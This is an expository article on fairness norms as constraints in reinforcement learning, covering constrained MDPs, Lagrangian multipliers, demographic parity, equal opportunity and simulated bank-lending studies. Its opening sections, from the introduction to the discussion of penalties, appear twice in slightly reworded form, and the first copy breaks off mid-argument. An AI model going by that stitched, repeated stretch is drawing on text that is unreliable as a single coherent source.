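# Fairness and other norms as constraints in reinforcement learning

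## Constraints in reinforcement learning and measures of fairness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to each outcome, such as the profit on a loan or the points in a game. It seldom covers everything the designer cares about. A bank wants profit, for example, but the law and its own policy may also require it to treat groups of applicants fairly. The designer can leave the reward unchanged and write such a norm as a constraint. The program then searches for the highest reward among the behaviors that satisfy the norm. Much of the mathematics comes from work on physical safety, where the norm is that a robot must not hit anyone or a reactor must not overheat.

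### Markov decision processes

The usual model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) describes it with four parts: a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, the probability that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state, and the reward for taking that action in that state. The next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything about the past that matters. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability.

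Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, build a small MDP in which a bank deals repeatedly with the same applicant. The state is a credit record of two numbers, $\alpha$ for good marks and $\beta$ for bad ones, and the bank estimates the chance of repayment as $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The bank can offer a loan or deny it. A repaid loan adds 1 to $\alpha$ and a default adds 1 to $\beta$. A denial can also add to $\beta$, because a refused applicant may turn to more expensive credit and become less able to repay. The reward is the bank's expected profit minus a deduction for risk.

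An invented example shows why the sequence of decisions matters. Take an applicant with the record (3, 1), an interest rate of 30 per cent and no deduction for risk. The chance of repayment is 0.75, so each dollar lent earns on average 0.75 × 0.30 − 0.25 × 1 = −0.025 dollars, and a bank that considers only this loan refuses. But a repayment would move the record to (4, 1), where the chance of repayment is 0.8 and the next loan earns 0.04 dollars on average. Over two rounds the bank expects −0.025 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.005 dollars, so a bank that looks one step further lends. If it refuses instead, and the refusal adds 1 to $\beta$, the record becomes (3, 2) and the chance of repayment falls to 0.6, so the refusal itself makes the applicant a worse risk. Most fairness research, as Nashed and colleagues point out, deals with predictive systems that make decisions one at a time, where such effects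 do not appear.

The best policy $\pi$ is the one with the highest expected total reward,

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

### Adding a cost

A constrained MDP (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, has a second number beside the reward: a cost $c(s,a)$ for each state and action. The expected total cost $J_C(\pi)$ is the same sum with $c$ in place of $r$, and the problem becomes

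$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is a budget that the designer chooses. Several norms can have several costs, each with its own budget. For the bank, the cost might be 1 for every refusal of an applicant who would have repaid, and the budget one such wrongful refusal a month. The formulation has hardly changed since 1999: *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same definition. Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh (2022), in *SCALES*, use it as a common language for fairness, and translate a long list of fairness principles into rewards and costs of a CMDP so that a designer can compare the policies that follow from each.

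### Three strengths of constraint

A budget on expected total cost limits the average cost across runs. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates this with a chemical process that should stay below a maximum temperature. Suppose every time step above the maximum costs 1 and the budget is 1 per run. A policy that never overheats in nine runs out of ten, and spends ten steps above the maximum in the tenth, has an expected cost of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. It meets the budget exactly, even though one run in ten may wreck the plant. Similarly, a lender with an average budget of one wrongful refusal a month could meet it by making none for nine months and ten in the tenth.

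A state constraint rules out the overheating policy. It requires every state the system visits, in every run, to lie in a permitted set, and the policy violates it at the first hot step. Researchers also use the term more loosely. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) applies it to a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states, which is another budget and matches the strict version only when the limit is zero. The survey also lists the chance constraint, which limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. In the example, that probability is 0.1, although the expected number of hot steps is 1. The probability can never exceed the expected number of visits, so a designer who wants a probability of at most 0.1 can guarantee it by limiting expected visits to 0.1. This budget also excludes some policies that meet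 the chance constraint, including the overheating policy.

Some norms concern the order or number of events, so a breach cannot be detected from any single state. These norms are trajectory constraints, which are requirements on the whole sequence of states and actions. An example is "Do not refuse the same applicant a third time until a person has reviewed the file", where each refusal may be unobjectionable on its own. Researchers often write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements like "never A until B". A cap on the total cost of each run, rather than on the average across runs, is also a trajectory constraint.

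Three tools for the stronger constraints recur in the literature: state augmentation, barrier functions and Lyapunov functions. State augmentation adds a record of the past, such as a counter of refusals, to the state, so that a constraint on past events can be checked from the current state. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining budget to the state and requires the policy never to overspend it, in order to keep total cost within budget with probability 1. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) describes the other two tools, which come from control theory. Barrier functions are used to keep a system inside a permitted set once it is there, and Lyapunov functions are used to show that a system settles where it should and does not drift away.

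Stronger constraints reduce reward, so the strongest is not always the best choice. Wachi and colleagues note that policies which must be safe with probability 1 usually earn less than policies which must be safe on average. However, algorithms for expected budgets typically meet the constraint only once training has finished, whereas many algorithms for step-by-step constraints also meet it during training. This difference hardly matters in a simulator, but a bank that trained the first kind of algorithm on real applicants would be refusing people before its policy met the constraint.

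### Why a constraint and not a penalty

An alternative is to subtract the cost from the reward, so that the bank maximises profit minus $w$ dollars for each wrongful refusal. This requires an exchange rate between the norm and the goal, but nobody has a good way to put a dollar value on a wrongful refusal. If $w$ is too low, the bank will pay the penalty and continue to refuse people wrongfully. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a system that is penalised 100 for a collision but may still collide if it expects more reward elsewhere.

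Designers can adjust $w$ until the result looks right, but Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that the weight fixes a trade-off without setting the level of the norm. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent, and tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest weights gave an average of 54 per cent or less, and the six largest gave 75 per cent or more. They concede that a finer search might well have found a weight that worked, so the experiment is evidence only that tuning is laborious. Their point about accountability seems to me more important for norms.

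## Constraints in reinforcement learning and measures of fairness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. The reward is a number that the designer attaches to each outcome, such as the profit on a loan or the points in a game. It seldom covers everything the designer cares about. A bank wants profit, for example, but the law and its own policy may also require it to treat groups of applicants fairly. One way to make the program follow such a norm is to keep the reward unchanged and add the norm as a constraint. The program then looks for the highest reward it can get while satisfying the norm. Much of the mathematics comes from work on physical safety, where a norm might be that a robot must not hit anyone or a reactor must not overheat.

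### Markov decision processes

The usual model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) describes an MDP by four parts: a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, the probability that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state, and the reward for taking that action in that state. What happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything about the past that matters. A policy is a rule that, in each state, either picks an action or gives each action a probability.

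Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, use a small MDP to model a bank that deals repeatedly with the same applicant. The state is a credit record of two numbers, $\alpha$ for good marks and $\beta$ for bad ones, and the bank estimates the chance of repayment as $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The bank can offer or deny a loan. A repaid loan adds 1 to $\alpha$ and a default adds 1 to $\beta$. A denial can also add to $\beta$, because a refused applicant may turn to more expensive credit and become less able to repay. The reward is the bank's expected profit minus a penalty for risk.

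A made-up example shows why the sequence of decisions matters. An applicant has the record (3, 1), the interest rate is 30 per cent and there is no deduction for risk. The chance of repayment is 0.75, so each dollar lent brings on average 0.75 × 0.30 − 0.25 × 1 = −0.025 dollars, and a bank that considers only this loan refuses it. But repayment would move the record to (4, 1), where the chance of repayment is 0.8 and each dollar of the next loan earns 0.04 dollars on average. Over two rounds the bank expects −0.025 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.005 dollars, so a bank that also considers the next loan lends. If it refuses instead, and the refusal adds 1 to $\beta$, the record falls to (3, 2) and the chance of repayment to 0.6. Most fairness research, as Nashed and colleagues point out, deals with predictive systems that make decisions one at a time, where such effects do not appear.

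The best policy $\pi$ is the one with the highest expected total reward,

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

### Adding a cost

A constrained MDP (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, has a second number beside the reward: a cost $c(s,a)$ for each state and action. The expected total cost $J_C(\pi)$ is the same sum with $c$ in place of $r$, and the problem becomes

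$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is a budget that the designer chooses. Several norms can have several costs, each with its own budget. For the bank, the cost might be 1 for every refusal of an applicant who would have repaid, and the budget one such wrongful refusal a month. The formulation is still standard: *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same definition. Balakrishnan, Bi and Soh (2022), in *SCALES*, use it as a common language for fairness, and translate a range of fairness principles into the rewards and costs of a CMDP so that a designer can compare the policies that follow from each.

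### Three strengths of constraint

A budget on expected total cost limits only the average cost across runs. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates this with an industrial process that should stay below a maximum temperature. Suppose each time step above the maximum costs 1 and the budget is 1 per run. A policy that never overheats in nine runs out of ten, but spends ten steps above the maximum in the other, has an expected cost of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. It meets the budget even though one run in ten may wreck the plant. Similarly, a lender limited to an average of one wrongful refusal a month could make none for nine months and ten in the next.

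A state constraint rules this out. It requires every state the system visits, in every run, to lie in a permitted set, so the overheating policy violates it at the first hot step. Researchers also use the term more loosely. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists under "state constraint" a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states. This is again a budget, and it matches the strict version only when the limit is zero. The survey also lists the chance constraint, which limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. In the example, that probability is 0.1, although the expected number of hot steps is 1. The probability can never exceed the expected number of visits, so a designer who wants a probability of at most 0.1 can guarantee it by limiting expected visits to 0.1. That limit also excludes some policies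 that would have been acceptable, including the overheating policy.

Some norms concern the order or number of events, so a breach cannot be detected from any single state. "Do not refuse the same applicant a third time until a person has reviewed the file" is a trajectory constraint, a requirement on the whole sequence of states and actions. Each refusal may be unobjectionable on its own. Researchers often write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements like "never A until B". A cap on the total cost of every run, rather than on the average over runs, is also a trajectory constraint.

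State augmentation adds a record of the past, such as a counter of refusals, to the state, so that a condition on history becomes a condition on the current state. *Saute RL* (2022) uses it to keep total cost within budget with probability 1. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) covers two further tools, both from control theory. Barrier functions are used to keep a system inside a permitted set once it is there, and Lyapunov functions to show that a system settles where it should and does not drift away.

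Wachi and colleagues note that policies which must be safe with probability 1 usually earn less reward than policies which must be safe on average. The two kinds of constraint also differ in how they are treated during learning. Algorithms for expected budgets typically aim to meet the required level by the end of training, whereas those for step-by-step constraints typically try to meet it during training as well. This difference hardly matters in a simulator, but a bank that learned on real applicants would be refusing people before its policy met the constraint.

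### Why a constraint and not a penalty

The obvious alternative is to subtract the cost from the reward, so that the bank maximises profit minus $w$ dollars for each wrongful refusal. This requires weighing the norm against the goal, and nobody has a good way to put a dollar value on a wrongful refusal. If $w$ is too low, the bank can maximise this total by paying the penalty and continuing to make wrongful refusals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a system that receives a penalty of 100 for a collision but may still collide if it expects more reward elsewhere.

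Designers can adjust $w$ until the result looks right, but Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a weight fixes a trade-off without specifying the level at which the norm is met. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent, and tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest weights gave an average of 54 per cent or less, and the six largest gave 75 or more. They concede that a finer search might well have found a weight that worked, so the experiment is evidence only that tuning is laborious. For norms, their point about accountability probably matters more. Outsiders can check a stated limit and see when it is relaxed, whereas lowering a weight also relaxes the norm but can pass for routine tuning. They think a penalty may fit better where a quantity is a mere preference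 or no particular threshold is meaningful.

A defender of penalties can reply that the usual way of solving a constrained problem brings the exchange rate straight back. The Lagrangian method turns the CMDP into

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

The Lagrangian multiplier $\lambda$ is a weight on the cost. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the cost exceeds the budget and lowers it, but never below zero, when the cost is below the budget. With a budget of 1, a measured cost of 3 and a step size of 0.1, $\lambda$ rises by 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2. At any moment, the algorithm is maximising reward minus a penalty, and a fixed penalty is the case where the step size is zero.

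The reply is right about the mathematics, but with a constraint the designer states the level and the algorithm searches for the rate that produces it. When Ramirez and colleagues used their 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 of them reached the 70 per cent target. The designer still faces the trade-off. In well-behaved problems, the final multiplier measures how much a slightly larger budget would increase the reward. If it settles at 500 dollars, allowing one more wrongful refusal a month would raise the bank's profit by roughly that amount, so the bank has put a price on the norm even if nobody looks at the figure.

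Some constrained problems can't be solved with any fixed set of weights. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a robot must spend at least a third of its time in region 1, at least a third in region 2, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step solves the problem. A weighted reward would instead give the robot 1 for each step at the base and $\lambda$ for each step in either region. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the robot does best by returning to the base at every chance, and spends half its time there. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it does best by entering a region and never leaving. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, every policy scores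 the same, so the reward doesn't favor the right one. Giving the regions unequal weights makes the robot ignore the region with the lower weight. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose adjusting the weights, or multipliers, continually while the robot works and including them in the state. Under their assumptions, the long-run shares of time then meet the requirements with probability 1, even if the multipliers never converge.

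### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

A constraint needs a quantity to limit, and for fairness between groups the two commonest candidates are rates. Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

$$P(\text{loan} \mid \text{group A}) = P(\text{loan} \mid \text{group B}).$$

Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compares only those who qualify. In lending, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to:

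$$P(\text{loan} \mid \text{A, would repay}) = P(\text{loan} \mid \text{B, would repay}).$$

Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 80 in group A and 40 in group B would repay. Four lending rules give these counts:

| Rule | Loans in A (repaid + defaulted) | Loans in B (repaid + defaulted) | Approval rate, A and B | Approval rate among repayers, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to exactly those who would repay | 80 + 0 | 40 + 0 | 80%, 40% | 100%, 100% |
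| 60 loans per group, best risks first | 60 + 0 | 40 + 20 | 60%, 60% | 75%, 100% |
| 60 loans per group, B chosen at random | 60 + 0 | 24 + 36 | 60%, 60% | 75%, 60% |
| 60 loans per group, 30 of B's to repayers | 60 + 0 | 30 + 30 | 60%, 60% | 75%, 75% |

The top row satisfies equal opportunity but fails demographic parity, which illustrates one of Hardt and colleagues' two objections to parity: it forbids even a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates. Their other objection, shown in the third row, is that parity allows the bank to pick carefully in group A and carelessly in group B as long as the approval rates match. In that row, 36 people in B get loans they cannot repay. The last row satisfies both measures, but only because the bank rejects 10 people in B who would have repaid and lends to 30 who will not. A practical weakness of equal opportunity is that it depends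 on knowing who would have repaid, which a bank never finds out about the people it refused.

In an MDP both measures become averages over time. Wen and colleagues give each applicant a separate reward of 1 whenever the bank offers a loan, and define demographic parity as an equal average of that reward in the two groups, or one equal to within a tolerance $\epsilon$. For equal opportunity the average covers only people who start out qualified, and they still count if their records decay after repeated refusals. Wen and colleagues also prove that the best fair policy may have to randomise, which is never necessary in an MDP without constraints. Suppose half of group A are good risks, everyone in a much smaller group B is an equally bad risk, and the bank wants to lend to the good half of A. Parity then requires loans for half of B, and the bank has to choose the recipients at random because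 it cannot distinguish the members of B by their records.

Parity in this form constrains an expectation. Like any average, an expectation can balance out differences over time, so a lender could favour one group for a year and the other afterwards and still comply. If the norm required equal rates at every moment, the state would need to include running counts for each group.

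## Bank lending: equal treatment as a limit on expected cost

Lending is a common test case for fair reinforcement learning because a loan changes the borrower's record. The simulated banks have similar designs. In *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), applicants arrive one at a time from two groups. The simulator draws each applicant's credit score from their group's distribution, and one group starts with a lower average. Applicants with higher scores are more likely to repay. When an applicant repays a loan, the whole group's scores shift upward. The bank's reward at each step is the change in its cash.

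### How a fair rule can widen a gap

The case for modelling these later effects began with *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018), which studies a single round of lending. It compares how a group's average credit score changes when a bank lends under demographic parity, equal opportunity, or no constraint. In its model, a repaid loan raises the borrower's score, a default lowers it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged.

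Here is an invented case. A repaid loan earns the bank 1 and a default costs it 4, so the bank wants to lend only to people whose chance of repaying is above 80 per cent. Repayment adds 75 points to the borrower's score and default takes off 150, so a loan helps the borrower on average if the chance is above 67 per cent. Group A has 1,000 people, of whom 800 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying and the rest 40 per cent. Group B has 100 people: 20 with a 90 per cent chance, 30 with 70 per cent and 50 with 40 per cent. Left alone, the bank lends to 80 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B. Lending to more of B, best risks first, has these effects:

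| Lending rate in B | Bank's profit on B | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10 | +10.5 |
| 50% | −5 | +12.75 |
| 80% | −65 | −5.25 |

Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants in both groups. Because A is profitable and ten times as large as B, the bank keeps A's approval rate at 80 per cent and raises B's to match. A's average score rises by 42 points and B's falls by 5.25, so the gap between them grows by about 47 points, compared with 31.5 without the constraint. If the groups were the same size, the bank would lose less by cutting A's approval rate than by lending to B's riskiest applicants, and B's average would not fall.

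Liu and colleagues use the term "outcome curve" for how a group's average score change varies with the lending rate. The curve rises to a peak and then falls, eventually below zero. They prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each put the disadvantaged group anywhere on the curve, and that neither is always better. Equal opportunity can even make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without the constraint, if it was already approving a larger share of the applicants who would repay in that group than in the other. In this model, a bank that only pursues profit never lowers a group's average score, provided its lending threshold is stricter than the borrower's own break-even point, as in the table.

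That last result depends partly on the assumption that refusals do no harm, which Wen and colleagues drop in their loan MDP. Liu and colleagues also show that fairness constraints do better when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, since it then lends too little to begin with. So I don't read the paper as a case against parity, because it shows that parity's effect depends on facts about borrowers that are not part of the constraint. If the bank knows how loans change scores, Liu and colleagues suggest swapping the goal and the constraint, so that the bank maximises the disadvantaged group's average score subject to a limit on lost profit. In the table, a bank willing to give up 15 units of profit would lend to half of B.

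Later work extended the question to many rounds. Google's *ML-fairness-gym* is a set of components for building simple simulations of a decision system and the people it affects. D'Amour and colleagues used such simulations in 2020 to study lending. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, summarise the finding that neither a snapshot nor a single round of feedback is enough to understand the long-term consequences. Zhang (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, studied where such a process settles and found that a constraint imposed at each step can either promote equality or worsen disparity. The outcome depends on what drives changes in people's qualifications and on how group membership affects the features the bank sees.

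### Solving the constrained problem

If the bank knows how its decisions change later scores, it can build this knowledge into the constraint. For an MDP with a finite number of states, Wen and colleagues do so with a linear programme, which maximises a weighted sum of unknown quantities subject to limits on other weighted sums. The unknowns are the occupancy measure $x(s,a)$. In their version this is the share of discounted time that applicants spend in state $s$ and receive action $a$. The programme is

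$$\max_{x \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

subject to, for every state $s'$,

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $\mu(s')$ is the share of applicants who start in $s'$ and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving there from $s$ after action $a$. The second line is bookkeeping. Time spent in a state must equal the time that starts there plus the time that flows in from other states. Any $x$ that satisfies it corresponds to a real policy, which chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$.

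Demographic parity adds one more line. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' shares of the applicants, then

$$\frac{1}{p_A}\sum_{s\in A} x(s,\text{loan}) \;=\; \frac{1}{p_B}\sum_{s\in B} x(s,\text{loan}).$$

The equal-treatment requirement is a limit on expected cost, as in a CMDP. Each loan in group A adds $1/p_A$ to the cost, each loan in group B subtracts $1/p_B$, and the expected total may not exceed zero. A second cost with the signs reversed rules out a gap in the other direction. Because the objective and constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns, a computer can find the exact optimum in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The method requires known transition probabilities and group membership that never changes.

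A single round of lending shows what the solution looks like. In the earlier table, 80 of the 100 people in group A and 40 of the 100 in group B would repay. Suppose the bank can identify them, and that a repaid loan earns 10 and a default costs 20. Without a constraint, the bank lends to exactly those 120 people and earns 1,200. Under parity it could lend to 80 people in each group, but the 40 defaults in B would cut its profit to 400. The programme's solution is instead to make 40 loans in each group, for a profit of 800. The bank approves each person in A who would repay with probability one half and leaves its lending to B unchanged, so A loses 40 loans and B gains none, which is known as levelling down.

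The Lagrangian method reaches the same answer by trial and error. The constraint is that A may not get more loans than B, and its multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero. A good loan in A is worth $10-\lambda$ to the algorithm, and a bad loan in B is worth $-20+\lambda$. At first the bank makes 80 loans in A and 40 in B, which is 40 over the limit. With a step size of 0.075, $\lambda$ rises by 3 each round until it reaches 12. No loan in A is then worth making, so A gets none while B still gets 40, and $\lambda$ falls back to 9. After that, $\lambda$ alternates between 9 and 12, and A's loans alternate between 80 and none.

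The average is 40, as the linear programme requires, and the multiplier fluctuates around the true price of the constraint, which is 10 for each extra loan in A. But the bank lends equally to the two groups only on average, never in any single round. To recover the linear programme's policy, the bank has to randomise between the two policies or average them. The Lagrangian method needs only measured lending rates, not transition probabilities, so it also works in problems that are too large or too poorly understood for a linear programme.

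### Parity in the long run and parity at every step

*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) places Wen and colleagues' constraint alongside return parity, which requires two groups to have roughly equal expected long-run rewards under the policies applied to them. The reward can be whatever matters to the applicants, such as the number of loans they receive.

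Wen and colleagues tested their version in a simulation based on credit scores from the American company FICO, allowing a gap in lending rates of up to 0.10. A bank that ignored group membership and maximised its reward earned 10.43, with a gap of 0.42. A bank that imposed parity but assumed its decisions would not change anyone's record earned 10.41, with a gap of 0.14. A bank that accounted for changes to people's records earned 10.40 and met the limit, with a gap of 0.10. A fourth bank gave everyone the same chance of a loan whatever their record, which guarantees parity however records change, and earned 10.00.

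Parity therefore reduced the bank's reward by about 0.3 per cent. Modelling later effects helped modestly, and hardly at all under equal opportunity, where ignoring them gave a gap of 0.11 instead of 0.10. Wen and colleagues chose some of the parameters by hand, including the harm done by a refusal, because estimating them would require data that follow borrowers over time. The figures show that the method works, but not how much it would matter to an actual lender.

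Return parity leaves open the problem of the alternating bank, which can favour one group now and the other later. Deng and colleagues rule this out by requiring the groups' expected lending rates to match at every step $h$ of an episode:

$$P(\text{loan at step } h \mid A) = P(\text{loan at step } h \mid B) \quad\text{for } h = 1,\dots,H.$$

The bank still maximises its reward over the whole episode. For equal opportunity, both probabilities are calculated only over people who would repay at that step. If the same people stay in the system throughout, exact parity at every step implies parity in the long run, but not the reverse, because the long-run figure is a sum of the step figures.

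The stricter constraint makes the problem harder to solve. In Deng and colleagues' model, the bank sees an applicant's score but not whether the applicant would repay. Requiring the policy to depend only on the score adds conditions in which unknowns are multiplied together, so the linear programme becomes a quadratically constrained one. Such problems are NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves all large cases efficiently. Deng and colleagues use a commercial solver with a time limit of 300 seconds.

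Their algorithm also has to learn the transition probabilities. It estimates them from past episodes, adds a bonus for trying actions it has seldom tried, and allows a margin on the parity constraint that shrinks as the data grow. They prove that, with high probability and after enough episodes, both the lost reward and the violation of parity shrink roughly in proportion to $k^{-1/3}$, where $k$ is the number of episodes, so cutting the bound to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many episodes. The proof also assumes that every state can follow every other state with some minimum probability, and that the best fair policy gives both approval and refusal some minimum probability at every score. The first condition means an applicant could go from the lowest score to the highest in one step, which does not happen with real credit scores.

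They also ran the algorithm on FICO data with five score levels, eight steps per episode and up to about 262,000 episodes. At a given reward, it violated the fairness constraint less than a policy trained with a fairness penalty, and its results varied less between runs. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm does not remove the harm Liu and colleagues described. That harm comes from a mismatch between the bank's reward and the borrowers' welfare, which equal rates at every step do not correct.

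### Fairness while the bank is still learning

A bound that shrinks with experience allows unfair treatment of early applicants. To avoid this, Wen and colleagues propose that the bank start with the policy that gives everyone the same chance of a loan. The bank uses it for a fixed number of applicants, estimates the transition probabilities from their outcomes, and then switches to the best policy that is fair according to the estimates. With high probability, every policy the bank uses satisfies parity within the tolerance, as long as the first policy visits every combination of state and action often enough.

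The drawback is the length of the first phase, for which the paper gives a formula. A small problem might have 20 states, two actions, ten decisions per applicant and rewards between 0 and 1. If the rarest combination of state and action takes up 1 per cent of the time, the tolerance is 0.1 and the permitted chance of failure is 5 per cent, the formula requires about 53 trillion applicants. Such bounds are usually far more cautious than necessary, but a bank could not use this one in practice to decide when to switch.

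The algorithm in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) learns while it acts on the population, and may sacrifice short-term profit or fairness to move the population towards a better long-run state. Requiring parity at every step would forbid a temporary gap even if it helped to close a larger one later. Yin and colleagues prove probabilistic bounds on cumulative loss and cumulative violations of fairness. A cumulative bound limits total unfair treatment but lets much of it fall on the people who apply first. Their experiments take the starting population from real data but model its later behaviour with evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies become more common. The experiments show that the algorithm can adapt to dynamics it was not told about, but they test this only within a family of models that the researchers chose.

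The strictest guarantee comes from work on several tasks at once. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, consider systems with more than one goal, such as a recommender that should attract clicks and also keep users for the long term. Equal results on clicks do not ensure equal results on retention. They give each task $m$ its own reward $r_m$ and require, for every task and every pair of groups,

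$$\big|J_A(r_m) - J_B(r_m)\big| \le \epsilon,$$

where $J_A(r_m)$ is group A's expected total reward on the task. Each group has its own transition probabilities and may have its own policy.

While its estimates are still poor, the algorithm combines an optimistic estimate of one group's reward with a pessimistic estimate of the other's, and keeps only the policies for which even this exaggerated gap is within $\epsilon$. With high probability, no policy it uses then violates the constraint in any episode. This guarantee requires the designer to supply a starting policy that is already fair on every task, with a known gap $\epsilon_0$ smaller than $\epsilon$. The algorithm uses this policy to gather data until it can certify a better one. The bound on lost reward grows as $\epsilon_0$ approaches $\epsilon$, because a starting policy near the limit leaves little room to experiment. A bank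 could start with the equal-chance policy if the only task were to equalise lending rates. It would be harder to find a policy that also equalised, say, repayments or later credit scores.

Song and colleagues first tested the method on a chain of seven states in which a simulated swimmer tries to reach the right-hand end. One task rewards arrival and the other rewards passing the third state. An earlier algorithm that enforced fairness only on the first task was clearly unfair on the closely related second task. For larger problems they use a version without the guarantee, which updates one group's policy at a time and has a separate Lagrangian multiplier for each constraint. The "groups" here are simulated robots with different bodies, such as a running robot with normal feet and one with feet twice as large, and the tasks are running forwards and backwards. The largest gap was between 17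 and 58 per cent smaller than with an algorithm that alternated its single constraint between the tasks. In the example with the large feet, it was 166 instead of 392. The experiments provide little evidence about people, but they show how quickly the constraints multiply, since every pair of groups needs two for each task.

### When the measure is a ratio

The parity constraints so far work smoothly because the number of people in each group is fixed. Real applications come in waves, and then it matters whether the bank averages its approval rates or pools its decisions. Consider two steps of lending:

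| | First step | Second step | Sum of step rates | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 of 2 (0.50) | 90 of 100 (0.90) | 1.40 | 91 of 102 (0.89) |
| Group B | 70 of 100 (0.70) | 70 of 100 (0.70) | 1.40 | 140 of 200 (0.70) |

A constraint on the sum of the step rates treats the two groups as equal, although 89 per cent of A's applicants got loans and only 70 per cent of B's did. In group A, one approval adds 0.5 to the sum in the first step but only 0.01 in the second, so people in the same group count differently depending on when they apply. Xu and colleagues call this flaw temporal discrimination. A bank can raise a group's sum with fewer loans by approving people when few apply.

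Equal approval rates at every step don't solve this either. Suppose the bank approves 50 per cent of both groups in the first step and 90 per cent in the second. If group A has 10 applicants and then 100, while group B has 100 and then 10, the pooled approval rates are 86 per cent for A and 54 per cent for B.

Xu and colleagues therefore compare pooled rates. Their measure, Equal Long-term Benefit Rate (ELBERT), divides a group's expected total supply $N$, such as loans granted, by its expected total demand $D$, such as applications. For equal opportunity, $N$ counts loans to people who would repay and $D$ counts everyone who would repay. The bank's decisions affect $D$ because they change who is creditworthy later. Wen and colleagues avoid this by counting only people who were qualified at the start, so their denominator stays fixed.

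Some ratios still fit into a CMDP. Suppose that $N$ is the number of wrongful refusals, $D$ is the number of applications, and the norm is that their ratio may not exceed a fixed target $c$. As $D$ is positive, both sides can be multiplied by it:

$$\frac{N}{D} \le c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N - cD \le 0.$$

Both $N$ and $D$ are expected totals, so $N - cD$ is one too. Its cost at each step is $n(s,a) - c\,d(s,a)$, where $n$ and $d$ are the wrongful refusals and applications at that step. The budget is zero. With a target of $c = 0.05$, each application subtracts 0.05 from the total and each wrongful refusal adds 1. This is an ordinary CMDP constraint, so both the linear programme and the Lagrangian method can handle it.

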